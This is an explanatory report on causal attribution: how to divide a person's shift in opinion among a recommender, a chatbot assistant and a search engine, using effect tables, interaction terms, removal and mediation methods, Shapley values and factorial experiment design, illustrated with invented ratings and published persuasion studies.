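# Dividing a person's change of belief or behavior among several AI systems: removal, mediation and Shapley methods

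## The problem and the example used throughout

Causal attribution is the attempt to divide an effect among the causes that jointly produced it. The effect may be a change in what a person believes or does. The causes may be three AI systems that the person used over the same weeks: a recommender, which chooses and orders the posts or videos in a feed; an assistant, which is a chatbot that answers questions; and a search engine, which returns ranked results, now often with an AI-written summary.

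Each of these systems can shift an opinion by itself and can also change what the other two do. For example, a clip in the feed leads someone to ask the assistant a question, the assistant's answer mentions a report, the person searches for the report, and the resulting clicks may alter the feed. Each of these links is a hand-off, meaning that one system causes a person to use another or changes what the other shows. If the person's opinion has moved by the end of the month, the question of how much of the movement came from each system can have several defensible answers, even for an analyst who knows exactly what the person would have thought under every combination of systems.

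### What each system can do to one person

Some of the best recent evidence on recommenders comes from a summer 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their partisanship did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off for people who already had it had almost no effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them afterwards, which helps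 explain why switching it off changed so little.

Studies of assistants have much larger samples. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The frontier models of early 2025 moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points out of 100, relative to a control group. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. The models had instructions to persuade, which a chatbot in daily use normally doesn't have, so these figures are closer to an assistant's persuasive capability than to its usual effect.

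Later work supports this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pools 16,088 conversations with either human persuaders or models as recent as GPT-5.4, and reports that the models shifted political attitudes more than the human experts did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations also had sizable effects on political behavior, but that effects on attitudes and effects on behavior do not always correspond.

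The search evidence is more modest. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on debated health topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes toward their stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Summaries that stressed harms also had a clear effect on behavioral intentions and policy support, but summaries that stressed benefits had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

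All of these experiments isolate one system, but people do not use these systems in isolation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *From SERPs to Sound*. They gave 483 people both a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, and varied which came first. People who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, so the exposure order, the order in which a person meets the systems, can matter. But because every participant got both, the results cannot show what the page or the podcast would have done alone, and dividing the effect between them would require more comparisons.

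### Why anyone wants a share

Courts already have to make this kind of division. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine. She said that early use had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Her lawyers had to show only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not that social media caused her struggles, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*.

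ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found both companies' negligence met that test. This settled whether each had contributed, but the jury still had to decide how to divide responsibility for the damages, which is a different kind of question. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the jury set compensatory damages at $3 million and made Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for 30 percent. Both companies have appealed.

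A jury dividing responsibility may weigh how badly each company behaved as well as how much its product did, so the 70 and 30 percent shares should not be read as measurements of cause. The answer still has the form that interests an analyst here, with one number per system and the numbers adding up to the whole. The two percentages add up to 100 without TikTok and Snap, which the woman had also sued but which settled before the trial.

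The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that thousands of similar suits by individuals, school districts and local governments are pending. One plaintiff, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, brought claims over the products of Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and all but Snap had settled with her by late October 2026. These suits concern feeds and design features, not chatbots, but a court dividing a harm among a feed, an assistant and a search engine would have to make the same kind of calculation.

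### Potential outcomes and the effect table

A system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Statisticians define effects using potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each possible exposure. With three systems, each either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible exposures, so each person has eight potential outcomes. Only one of the eight happens, so researchers usually estimate averages by comparing groups of people with different exposures.

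An invented example avoids this problem because we can choose all eight potential outcomes. Suppose a person rates the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the center" on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Researchers use such sliders; *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) has one in its survey before and after an AI conversation. Suppose the person would end the month at 40 with no system at work, at 44 with the recommender alone, and at 60 with all three systems. Subtracting 40 from each of the eight potential outcomes gives the effect of each combination. The effect table lists these effects, from none of the systems to all of them.

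| Systems at work | Points moved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Recommender | 4 |
| Assistant | 6 |
| Search | 2 |
| Recommender and assistant | 16 |
| Recommender and search | 6 |
| Assistant and search | 8 |
| All three | 20 |

The first row is zero by definition, because the analyst measures the other rows from it. The last row is the combined effect, which is the outcome with all the listed systems at work minus the outcome with none of them. Anyone asking for each system's share wants to divide this effect, which is 20 points here.

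Y(T) is the person's rating when the set of systems T is active, and v(T) = Y(T) − Y(none) is the effect of that set. If R, A and S stand for the recommender, assistant and search, their combined effect is v(RAS) = 60 − 40 = 20.

### Where the extra eight points come from

The effects of the systems acting alone add up to 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 points. Their combined effect is 20, so 8 points appear only when systems work together. Interaction terms show which combinations these points come from. A combination's interaction term is the part of its effect left after subtracting everything its smaller combinations account for.

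Start with the pairs, whose only smaller combinations are the single systems:

- Recommender with assistant: 16 − 4 − 6 = 6.
- Recommender with search: 6 − 4 − 2 = 0.
- Assistant with search: 8 − 6 − 2 = 0.

The first pair moves the person 6 points more than the sum of its members' separate effects. For each of the other two pairs, the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. An interaction term can also be negative. If the recommender and the assistant had repeated the same arguments and together moved the person only 8 points, their term would be 8 − 4 − 6 = −2.

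For all three systems the analyst subtracts the three single effects and then the three pair terms:

20 − (4 + 6 + 2) − (6 + 0 + 0) = 2.

The three-way term is the 2 extra points that search adds when the recommender and the assistant are both already at work. Search adds 2 points alone, 2 points to the recommender (from 4 to 6) and 2 points to the assistant (from 6 to 8), but it adds 4 points to the two together (from 16 to 20). Equivalently, combining the recommender and the assistant yields 8 extra points with search and 6 without it. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different ways to divide the credit for those 2 points.

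Leaving out the zeros, the combined effect is 4 + 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 20 points. Each of the first three terms can be attributed to a single system, but the remaining 8 points, two fifths of the combined effect, cannot.

At least two explanations would produce the same 16 in the table. The clips may have made the person more willing to believe the assistant's answers. Or they may have led the person to ask the assistant more questions, in which case some of the 6 points come from a hand-off from the clips to the assistant.

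### Two questions that sound alike

The assistant's effect has a definite size once the comparison is specified. Alone, the assistant moves the person 6 points. Added to the recommender, it moves the person another 12 points, from 4 to 16. These figures do not conflict, because they describe the assistant's effect without and with the recommender, and an experiment could in principle check both.

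"How much of the 20 points is due to the assistant?" asks for something else, namely the assistant's entry in an additive split: one number per system, with the numbers summing to the combined effect. The definition is very permissive. Here are three additive splits of the same 20 points:

| Rule | Recommender | Assistant | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All joint points to the recommender | 12 | 6 | 2 |
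| All joint points to the assistant | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| In proportion to what each does alone | 6⅔ | 10 | 3⅓ |

All three rules start from the same effect table and don't change its numbers. Choosing 14 rather than 6 as the assistant's share therefore adds no fact about the person. An experiment with a million participants would estimate the eight effects more precisely, but it wouldn't show which share to choose.

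In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between the questions. They observe that causal questions typically concern what would happen to one quantity if somebody intervened to change another. They instead want to find which mechanisms are responsible for a change that has already happened. In their example, a retailer sees average stock levels fall and wants to know why. The fall might come from a shift in demand forecasts, a change in the company's algorithms, or both.

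Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, gives the fullest account of why the second question is so much harder. He considers two causes in sequence, such as two advertisements, where seeing the first may lead someone to see the second or prevent it. He assumes that the analyst knows every potential outcome, so missing data cannot be the source of any difficulty. A single cause gets credit for the entire effect. With two causes, Weitze separates the effects that each produces individually from those that they produce jointly. Each cause gets credit for its individual effects, but there are reasonable grounds for crediting either one with a joint effect. In this report's example, removing the recommender eliminates the 6-point interaction, which seems to justify crediting the recommender, but removing the assistant eliminates the same 6 points.

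For many practical purposes, people should ask only the first question. Somebody who wants to know which two systems together move this person furthest can read the answer off the table (recommender and assistant, 16 points) without dividing anything. Weitze advises decision-makers to solve the decision problem directly when they can. But a court that must split damages has to produce numbers, and people who want to describe a tangled system briefly will keep asking for one figure per part.

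### Who met the question first

Advertisers have faced the same problem for years. A customer sees several ads and then buys, and the company wants to know which ad led to the purchase. One popular rule, last-touch attribution, gives all the credit to the last ad before the purchase. Weitze objects that an ad can get full credit under this rule without having had any effect. If the person in the running example used the search engine last, the rule would give search all 20 points, although search alone moves the person by 2. Marketing researchers responded with a large literature on "multi-touch" methods, most of it aimed at finding one best formula.

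Epidemiologists encountered the problem with diseases that require more than one exposure. If a case of illness needed two exposures, preventing either would have prevented the case, so the whole case can be attributed to each, and the attributed shares can add up to more than 100 percent of the cases. In 1988, Sander Greenland and James Robins took up the question of whether an exposure caused a particular patient's illness. This is hard to answer even with one cause, because nobody observes the same patient without the exposure.

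The classic tool in economics is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973, which splits a gap in average pay between two groups into a part that comes from differences in characteristics such as schooling and a part that comes from different pay for the same characteristics. Its simple form rules out ambiguity in the split by assumption, but economists who built more general versions found that the shares changed with the order of the calculation. Some of them, Weitze notes, now average over all orders, and others report several side by side.

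Three families of methods come from these fields. Removal methods take away one system, keep the others running and attribute the change in the outcome to the removed system. Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step, such as a hand-off to another system. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, is a system's added effect averaged over every order in which an analyst could switch on the systems.

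## Fixing the question: outcome, comparison and list of systems

All three families of methods use outcomes under different combinations of systems. Someone must first decide what to measure, what it means for a system to be absent, which systems to include, and what units to use. Any of these decisions can change a system's share, and sometimes the ranking, even though nothing about the person is different.

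### Beliefs, acts and dates

Suppose the outcome in the running example is whether the person signs a petition for the road charge, instead of their rating, and they sign if their rating at the end of the month is 55 or higher. The rating is 56 with the recommender and the assistant, and 60 when search is added. No other combination produces a rating above 48. So the person signs only when the recommender and the assistant are both present. Search doesn't affect whether they sign, although it raises the rating by at least 2 points whatever combination it is added to.

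Now suppose the person signs only at 58 or higher. The signature then requires all three systems, so removing any one of them, including search, would prevent it. Search, which previously got no credit, now has as strong a claim to credit as the other two, even though the ratings have not changed.

Effects can also differ between outcomes in real experiments. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, moving the AI summary from the middle of the results page to the top slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but made no detectable difference to people's intentions or their support for policies. An analyst separating the effect of the summary's words from the effect of its position would therefore give position some credit for the attitudes and perhaps none for the intentions. The intentions were self-reported, and the experiment did not follow people to see whether they acted on them.

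Confidence needs to be measured separately from agreement. Suppose the assistant brings the person's agreement rating to 46, and a search then turns up the same claim. The person may still answer 46 but feel much surer of it. A rating of agreement would show no effect from the search, though the search may have caused most of the change in certainty.

The date matters because effects fade at different speeds. Hackenburg and colleagues saw most of GPT-4o's effect fade within a month, while the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues studied kept following the accounts they had followed. In the running example, suppose that 40 percent of the assistant's 6-point effect remains after a month, along with all of the recommender's 4-point effect. The recommender then ranks above the assistant, by 4 points to 2.4. A campaign might care about the effect on election day, and a court about harm that lasted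 for years. An analyst who picks the date after seeing the results can choose which system ranks first.

### Compared with what

So far the baseline has been no system at all, which for a feed would mean seeing no feed. But a person without a personalized feed may well have a neutral one, which shows posts from the same accounts in chronological order. The invented ratings below add this neutral feed to the running example and leave out search.

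| Feed | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 40 | 46 |
| Neutral feed | 43 | 52 |
| Recommender | 44 | 56 |

The recommender alone moves the person 4 points compared with no feed, but only 1 point compared with the neutral feed, because most of the movement came from seeing posts about road charges, whatever their order. Two analysts who agree about every rating in the table can therefore report different effects, 4 or 1, if they use different comparisons.

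The assistant's effect also changes, from 6 points for someone with no feed to 9 points for someone with a neutral one (52 − 43). The combined effect of the recommender and the assistant drops from 16 points to 13, and their interaction term drops from 6 to 3 (13 − 1 − 9). So an analyst who changes the baseline for one system has to recompute the figures for all of them.

Published experiments already include such baselines. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, so their results concern how X selects and orders posts and provide little evidence about what would happen if people left X. Xu and colleagues' control group saw the same results page without a summary, so the experiment measured the effect of the summary but not the effect of searching. Listing these two figures side by side in an effect table as "the recommender" and "search" would be a mistake.

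The right baseline depends on who will use the answer. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to compare it with the older version. If last year's assistant moved people 5 points and this year's moves them 6, the update is responsible for 1 point. In a lawsuit over a design feature, the comparison is the same product without that feature. A parent thinking of banning an app needs to compare it with what the child would do instead.

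When one system feeds another, the comparison can remove either the second system's whole effect or only the part it added itself. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, illustrate this with trains. A delay to train A makes train B late, and B in turn delays train C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B inherits 10 minutes from A and adds 5 of its own, so that C is 15 minutes late. C would have been on time if B had arrived on time, but still 10 minutes late if B had merely added no delay of its own.

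An assistant answering a question that the feed prompted is in the position of train B. It gets credit for everything its answer led to if the comparison is with no answer, but only for what it added if the comparison is with an assistant that just repeats what the person had already heard in the feed. Janzing and colleagues prefer the narrower comparison for their purposes, partly because B's operator can act on B's own delay but not on A's. But they also hold that different notions of causal influence "coexist for good reasons", since each formalizes a different idea of what influence is.

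The comparison with whatever the person would have used instead is often the most realistic, but it's the hardest to determine. If someone who had only the assistant lost it and turned to search, they would end the month at 42 instead of 40. The assistant's effect would be 46 − 42 = 4 points instead of 6.

However, people may not substitute in this way. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, tracked the browsing of 308 US Chrome users. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8 percent of browsing sessions included one, and most chatbot use happened alongside a search engine. In a larger panel from the measurement company Comscore, people searched more around the time they took up a chatbot, though the rise was brief and the later estimates are noisy. These findings count against assuming that search simply fills the gap, but they don't prove that chatbots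 cause searching, since a difficult task may lead a person both to take up a chatbot and to search more. If losing the assistant also meant giving up the searches that went with it, a person who had used both would fall from 48 to 40, and the assistant's effect would be 8 points.

### What counts as one system

The AI-written summary on a search results page could count as part of the search engine or as a separate assistant. Gholami and colleagues treat it both ways in the same paper. When they sort sessions by tool, they label a session with a Google search and no chatbot visit "search only", whether or not a summary appeared. But when they analyze AI-generated answers, they group the summaries with the chatbots' replies.

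Both choices are reasonable, but they give different results for search. In search-only sessions, people visited an average of 17.2 other websites when a summary appeared and 12.1 when none did. Google tends to show summaries for complicated questions, which may explain much of the gap. An analyst who moves the sessions with summaries into an "AI answers" category gets an average of 12.1 for search. In the running example, if all of search's 2 points came from its AI summary, then "AI answers" move the person 8 points and search moves them 0, compared with 6 and 2 under the original list.

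Even when everyone agrees about what each system does, the shares can depend on how many systems the analyst lists. Suppose a person moves 12 points with three systems and doesn't move at all if any of them is missing. No system has a better claim than the others, so equal sharing gives each 4 points. Then one company buys two of the systems, and the analyst lists them as one. Equal sharing now gives each entry 6 points. The merged pair's total falls from 8 points to 6, and the third system's share rises from 4 to 6, even though the person saw exactly the same things.

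The Shapley value produces the same shares here because it credits interchangeable systems equally. This has become a practical problem in markets for AI training data, where a buyer may pay each supplier according to its Shapley value. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives the example of two suppliers whose data are valuable only together, so each earns half. If one registers under two names, and all three sets of data are necessary, each name earns a third, so that supplier collects two thirds. On a 12-point change, its share rises from 6 points to 8.

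They also prove that no scheme can both pay every registered name exactly its Shapley value and guarantee that suppliers gain nothing by splitting. The two-supplier case is enough to prove this. With *n* necessary parties, one that splits into *k* names multiplies its share by *nk*/(*n* + *k* − 1). For two parties and ten names the factor is 20/11, which would raise the 6 points to almost 11 out of 12. Splitting into only two names gains less. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that a voter who splits into two names can never quite double their share of voting power, as measured by a version of the Shapley value.

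Merging systems can raise or lower their combined credit, and so can splitting them, so an analyst can't correct for a known direction of bias. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, give a case in which merging raises it. Applied to AI systems, the case has four systems, any one of which moves the person 1 point, while any two move them 3, any three 6, and all four 9. The Shapley value gives each system 2¼ points, so two separate systems get 4½ in total, but the same two merged into one get 4⅔. Knudsen and Østerdal also show that, across a broad class of such problems, any rule that treats identical parties alike will sometimes reward merging or sometimes reward splitting. The analyst therefore still has to justify the list of systems, even with a better formula.

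Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group names before calculating anything, using evidence such as near-identical data. In their tests on duplicated data, this removed almost all the gain from cheating. But if a supplier divides its data into parts that don't overlap, the buyer can't detect the split from the data and needs outside evidence about who owns what. With consumer AI systems, the owners are usually public knowledge, so the difficulty is deciding whether to group by owner at all. A court that will send each company a bill has good reason to group by company, but an engineer who wants to know which component to change does not.

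A system that the analyst leaves off the list still affects the person. If the recommender runs the whole time but the analyst doesn't list it, the person's starting level is 44 instead of 40. The assistant's effect "alone" is then 56 − 44 = 12 points, twice what it was, because it includes the 6-point interaction with the recommender. Janzing and colleagues make the same point with three authors who each add a section to a document. A reader who doesn't know about the first author may credit the second with both sections.

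### Probabilities or odds

The last choice is the scale. Suppose the chance of signing the petition is 0.10 with neither the recommender nor the assistant, 0.20 with either one alone, and 0.36 with both. On the probability scale, the interaction term is 0.36 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.06.

Statisticians often work instead with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are 1/9 with neither system, 1/4 with one and 9/16 with both. Each system multiplies the odds by 2.25, whether or not the other is present. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each system adds about 0.81 to the log-odds and the interaction is zero. Using the ratio of probabilities gives yet another answer.

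| Scale | One system | Both systems | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | +0.10 | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Ratio of probabilities | ×2 | ×3.6 | Negative (3.6 is less than 2 × 2) |
| Ratio of odds | ×2.25 | ×5.06 | None |

On log-odds, each system has one effect, and the two effects add up to the whole. On probabilities, 0.06 of the 0.26 change belongs to neither system alone. Because the two systems are equally strong, any even-handed rule splits the credit in half on either scale. When the systems are unequal, the shares can also depend on the scale. For example, suppose the recommender stays the same but a stronger assistant multiplies the odds by 6, which by itself raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.40. If the analyst shares credit in proportion to what each system does alone, the recommender gets 25 percent on probabilities and 31 percent on log-odds.

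Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use when measuring interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67 percent with asbestos only, 0.95 percent with smoking only and 4.5 percent with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, because the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, but negative on the multiplicative scale, because the risk ratio for both exposures (about 41) is smaller than the product of the separate ratios (about 52).

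They favor reporting both scales, but think it's generally a mistake to leave out differences in probability, because those show how many more people are affected. If a drug raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 10 percent in another, the ratio is 2.5 in both, which gives no reason to prefer either group. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. In the petition example, giving the assistant to 1,000 people who have no recommender leads 100 more of them to sign, while giving it to 1,000 people who already have the recommender leads 160 more to sign. That difference matters to anyone who cares how many people act, but the odds ratio doesn't show it, because it is 2.25 in both cases.

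Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology leans toward the additive scale, partly for this reason. But according to *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, a multiplicative model is appropriate when causes act in successive stages, with one creating a vulnerable group and another acting on that group later. A hand-off between systems can have this structure. If clips double the chance that a person asks about road charges, and the assistant's answers double the chance that someone who asks will sign, the chance of signing by that route goes up fourfold. Each system doubles the chance at its own stage regardless of the other, so an interaction on probabilities would come entirely from multiplying the stages.

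A stronger objection is that no scale is privileged. If two causes both affect an outcome, their effects can't be exactly additive and exactly multiplicative at once, as the blog post *Interaction* (2013) points out, so some summary of the effects will always show an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol accept this and conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting, because it means only that both causes have an effect. Likewise, the 6-point interaction between the recommender and the assistant on the 0 to 100 rating depends on treating a point near 50 as worth the same as a point near 40. The interaction would disappear on a scale where the step from 46 to 56 equaled the step from 40 to 44.

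This seems right as a claim about what data can establish, but people who ask for a split usually have a purpose, and that purpose often determines which scale to use. If damages depend on how many people were harmed, probabilities are the natural unit. A researcher studying how a hand-off works may do better with ratios. One kind of interaction also remains under any change of scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. For example, if search raised the person's rating on its own but lowered it when the assistant was present, that reversal would appear on every such scale.

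In practice, researchers often use whichever scale their software reports. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives interactions on the odds scale by default. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61 percent examined interactions but only one reported an additive measure. They recommend reporting the underlying risks where possible. For the petition, these are 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36, from which a reader can calculate the interaction on any scale.

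## Measuring the effects of each combination of systems

Each entry in a real effect table is an average over a different group of people. How far an analyst can trust these averages depends on how each group came to have its combination of systems.

### The factorial experiment

In a factorial experiment, researchers randomly assign each person to one of the possible combinations of treatments. With three systems, they flip a coin three times per person to decide separately whether that person gets the recommender, the assistant and search. This gives eight groups of roughly equal size, one for each row of the effect table. At the end of the month, everyone rates the statement, and the researchers subtract the average rating of the group with no system from the average rating of each other group.

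Because coin flips determine each person's group, the groups differ in age, politics or interest in traffic policy only by chance. The average for the group with no system is therefore roughly what the other groups would have averaged without their systems.

Each extra system doubles the number of groups, so five systems need 32. Researchers can skip some combinations, but then they must assume the size of an interaction they haven't measured. If they skip the group with all three systems, for instance, they might assume the three-way interaction is zero. In the running example, this would put the combined effect at 18 points instead of 20.

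Such experiments are practical within a single product. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), researchers crossed five job-recommendation algorithms with two ways of displaying information, for ten groups in total. They invited 102,314 job seekers, of whom 18,947 enrolled. This design can show whether an algorithm works better with a particular display, but both are parts of the same recommender.

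An experiment that changes two features only together can't measure the effect of each one alone. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, had people click on ranked news stories and highlight the ones they liked. One ranking was the same for everyone and gave no extra weight to highlights. The other was strongly personalized and gave highlights a lot of weight. Comparing the two gives the features' joint effect, which is the last row of a four-row table. The two middle rows, with one feature each, come only from the team's simulations.

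### Forcing use or offering access

Under forced exposure, researchers make everyone in the "assistant" group have a conversation with the assistant. Under an eligibility design, they randomize only whether the assistant is available, and people with access choose how much to use it.

The two designs can give very different tables. Suppose that a conversation with the assistant moves anyone who has one by 20 points, whether or not they have seen the recommender's clips. The clips raise the share of people who ask the assistant about road charges from 30 to 60 percent, and also move people 4 points directly.

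| Systems at work | Everyone has to ask | People ask if they want to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant | 20 | 6 |
| Recommender and assistant | 24 | 16 |
| Interaction term | 0 | 6 |

The right-hand column matches the running example. The assistant moves people by an average of 0.30 × 20 = 6 points without the clips and 0.60 × 20 = 12 points with them. The whole 6-point interaction comes from the hand-off, in which the clips lead people to ask the assistant. It disappears under forced exposure because everyone asks, whether or not they saw the clips.

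Weitze recommends randomizing eligibility because assigning exposures directly overrides the choices that produce the indirect effects an analyst wants to attribute. Forced exposure is still the right design for measuring how persuasive a conversation is, but explaining what happened over an ordinary month requires letting people behave as they ordinarily would.

An eligibility design doesn't show whether the interaction arose because the clips led more people to ask (a hand-off) or because they made the answers more convincing, so researchers should record use as well as opinions. Since the researchers assigned the clips at random, a rise from 30 to 60 percent in the share of people who ask would show that a hand-off exists. It is harder to determine how many points of the change in opinion came from the hand-off, and this involves some cross-world quantities, which no experiment can observe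 directly.

Substitutes are a problem here too, because someone without access to one chatbot can open another. If 10 percent of the group without the assistant used an equally effective substitute, the measured effect of the assistant on people without clips would fall from 6 points to (0.30 − 0.10) × 20 = 4 points.

### How many people it takes

Measuring an interaction takes a much larger sample than measuring a simple effect. Suppose the ratings in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each group has 500 people. The standard error of a group's average, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is 25/√500 ≈ 1.12 points. Its square, the variance, is 1.25. When an analyst adds or subtracts independent averages, their variances add up, so the precision of a comparison depends on the number of groups in it and the weight on each.

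Suppose a two-by-two experiment tests only the recommender and the assistant, with 2,000 people in all. The recommender's main effect is its effect averaged over the groups with and without the assistant. In the running example, this is the average of 4 and 10, or 7 points. Each of the four group averages has a weight of one half in the calculation, so the variance of the estimated main effect is 4 × ¼ × 1.25 = 1.25 and its standard error is about 1.1 points.

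The interaction is the difference between the recommender's two effects, 10 − 4 = 6. All four group averages enter this calculation at full weight, so the variance is 4 × 1.25 = 5 and the standard error is about 2.2, twice that of the main effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many people. With 500 people per group, the experiment would detect a 6-point interaction about three times in four at the usual 5 percent significance level.

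The main effect is precise because all 2,000 people contribute to it, but it isn't an entry in the effect table. The table needs the recommender's effect alone, which is 4, and its 7-point main effect won't do instead. With all three systems and eight groups of 500, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Groups compared | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender alone | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
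| Combined effect | 20 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Recommender–assistant interaction | 6 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Three-way interaction | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |

An experiment with 4,000 people can measure the combined effect to within about 3 points either way, but is too small to establish whether the three-way term is positive. The term's 95 percent interval would typically run from about −4 to 8, and the experiment would detect the term only about one time in ten. To detect it four times in five, researchers would need about 9,800 people per group, or 78,400 in total. That's slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited across their three persuasion experiments.

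Asking people for their rating before the month begins greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If the first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the last, adjusting for the first reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 25 points to 15. The experiment then needs about 3,500 people per group, which is still more than most academic budgets allow.

Large platforms have enough users to estimate the three-way term precisely. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), researchers assigned Netflix users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. Groups of that size would reduce the standard error of the three-way term to 0.07 points. But each group saw more of a particular category of show, so the groups didn't form a factorial design. Netflix could also observe the outcome without a survey, whereas measuring opinions about road charges would require a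 million people per group to answer one.

### What existing experiments can fill in

Xu and colleagues' experiment on AI search summaries provides a single comparison. Each of its 2,004 participants saw a page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. There were five groups of about 400 people. One group saw no summary, and the other four saw a summary of around 100 words that stressed either benefits or harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

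GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so they contained no information that the control group lacked. On a six-point attitude scale, benefit summaries raised people's scores by 0.375 points and harm summaries lowered them by 0.398. These are the shifts of about a quarter of a standard deviation mentioned earlier. An analyst who pooled the two kinds of summary without reversing the sign of one would find almost no effect.

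If we treat the results page as "search" and the summary as a small "assistant", the experiment gives only the difference v(AS) − v(S), not the two entries separately. In the running example this difference is 8 − 2 = 6 points, and we can't tell from it that search contributes 2. The interaction between the page and the summary is also unknown, because nobody read the summary alone.

An analyst can still use the result by taking the page without a summary as the baseline. The first row of the table, for the page alone, is then zero, and the row for the summary alone is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Rows that include a recommender or a chatbot stay empty. The experiment was also a form of forced exposure, since nobody could click on the results. The summary therefore could not affect whether anyone visited a website.

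A brief search found no experiment that switched two or more of these AI systems on and off in every combination, although one may exist. The closest study found was *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (Epstein, Newland and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 536 US adults who knew little about Australian politics and asked them to choose between two candidates for prime minister. Each person used simulations of Google Search, X and the voice assistant Alexa, in random order. For 365 of them, all three simulations favored the same candidate. Participants stated their preference on an 11-point scale at the start and again after each platform.

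Preference for the favored candidate was 1.40 points above its starting level after one platform, 1.91 after two and 2.27 after three. These effects aren't additive in the sense that matters for an effect table, although Epstein and colleagues call them additive, apparently because each platform added something. The order was random, so each platform was equally likely to come first, second or third. If the effects had simply added up, the second and third platforms would each have added about another 1.40 points, for a total of 4.2. They added 0.51 and 0.36. Averaged over the three pairs, the interaction term is 1.91 − (2 × 1.40) = −0.89, which suggests that the platforms' effects largely overlapped.

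People also answered the same questions four times in a row, and some may have stuck to their earlier answers, which would shrink the later steps whatever the platforms did. A similar pattern appears with a single platform. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, repeatedly showed each voter biased content on one simulated platform. The first exposure raised the favored candidate's votes by 14 to 70 percent, depending on the platform, and the total increase after the third was only 22 to 98 percent.

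The experiment across platforms probably contains more information than its published averages. After the first platform, a person has used only that one, and after the second, only a pair. Sorting the answers by platform as well as by position would give a rough estimate of every row of the table. The estimates would be imprecise, since each single-platform estimate would be based on about 120 people. They also wouldn't include hand-offs, because the experiment moved people from one platform to the next.

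Other experiments vary the number of AI systems or how many of them oppose the participant, rather than which particular systems are present. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people one, three or five AI advisers for tasks such as predicting a stranger's income. Three advisers improved accuracy compared with one, and five brought no further gain. Counting the advisers was enough because they were designed to be interchangeable, each right 70 percent of the time. With systems as different as a recommender and a chatbot, an analyst has to know which ones were present. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) varied how many of three AI agents opposed the participant, but all three took part throughout.

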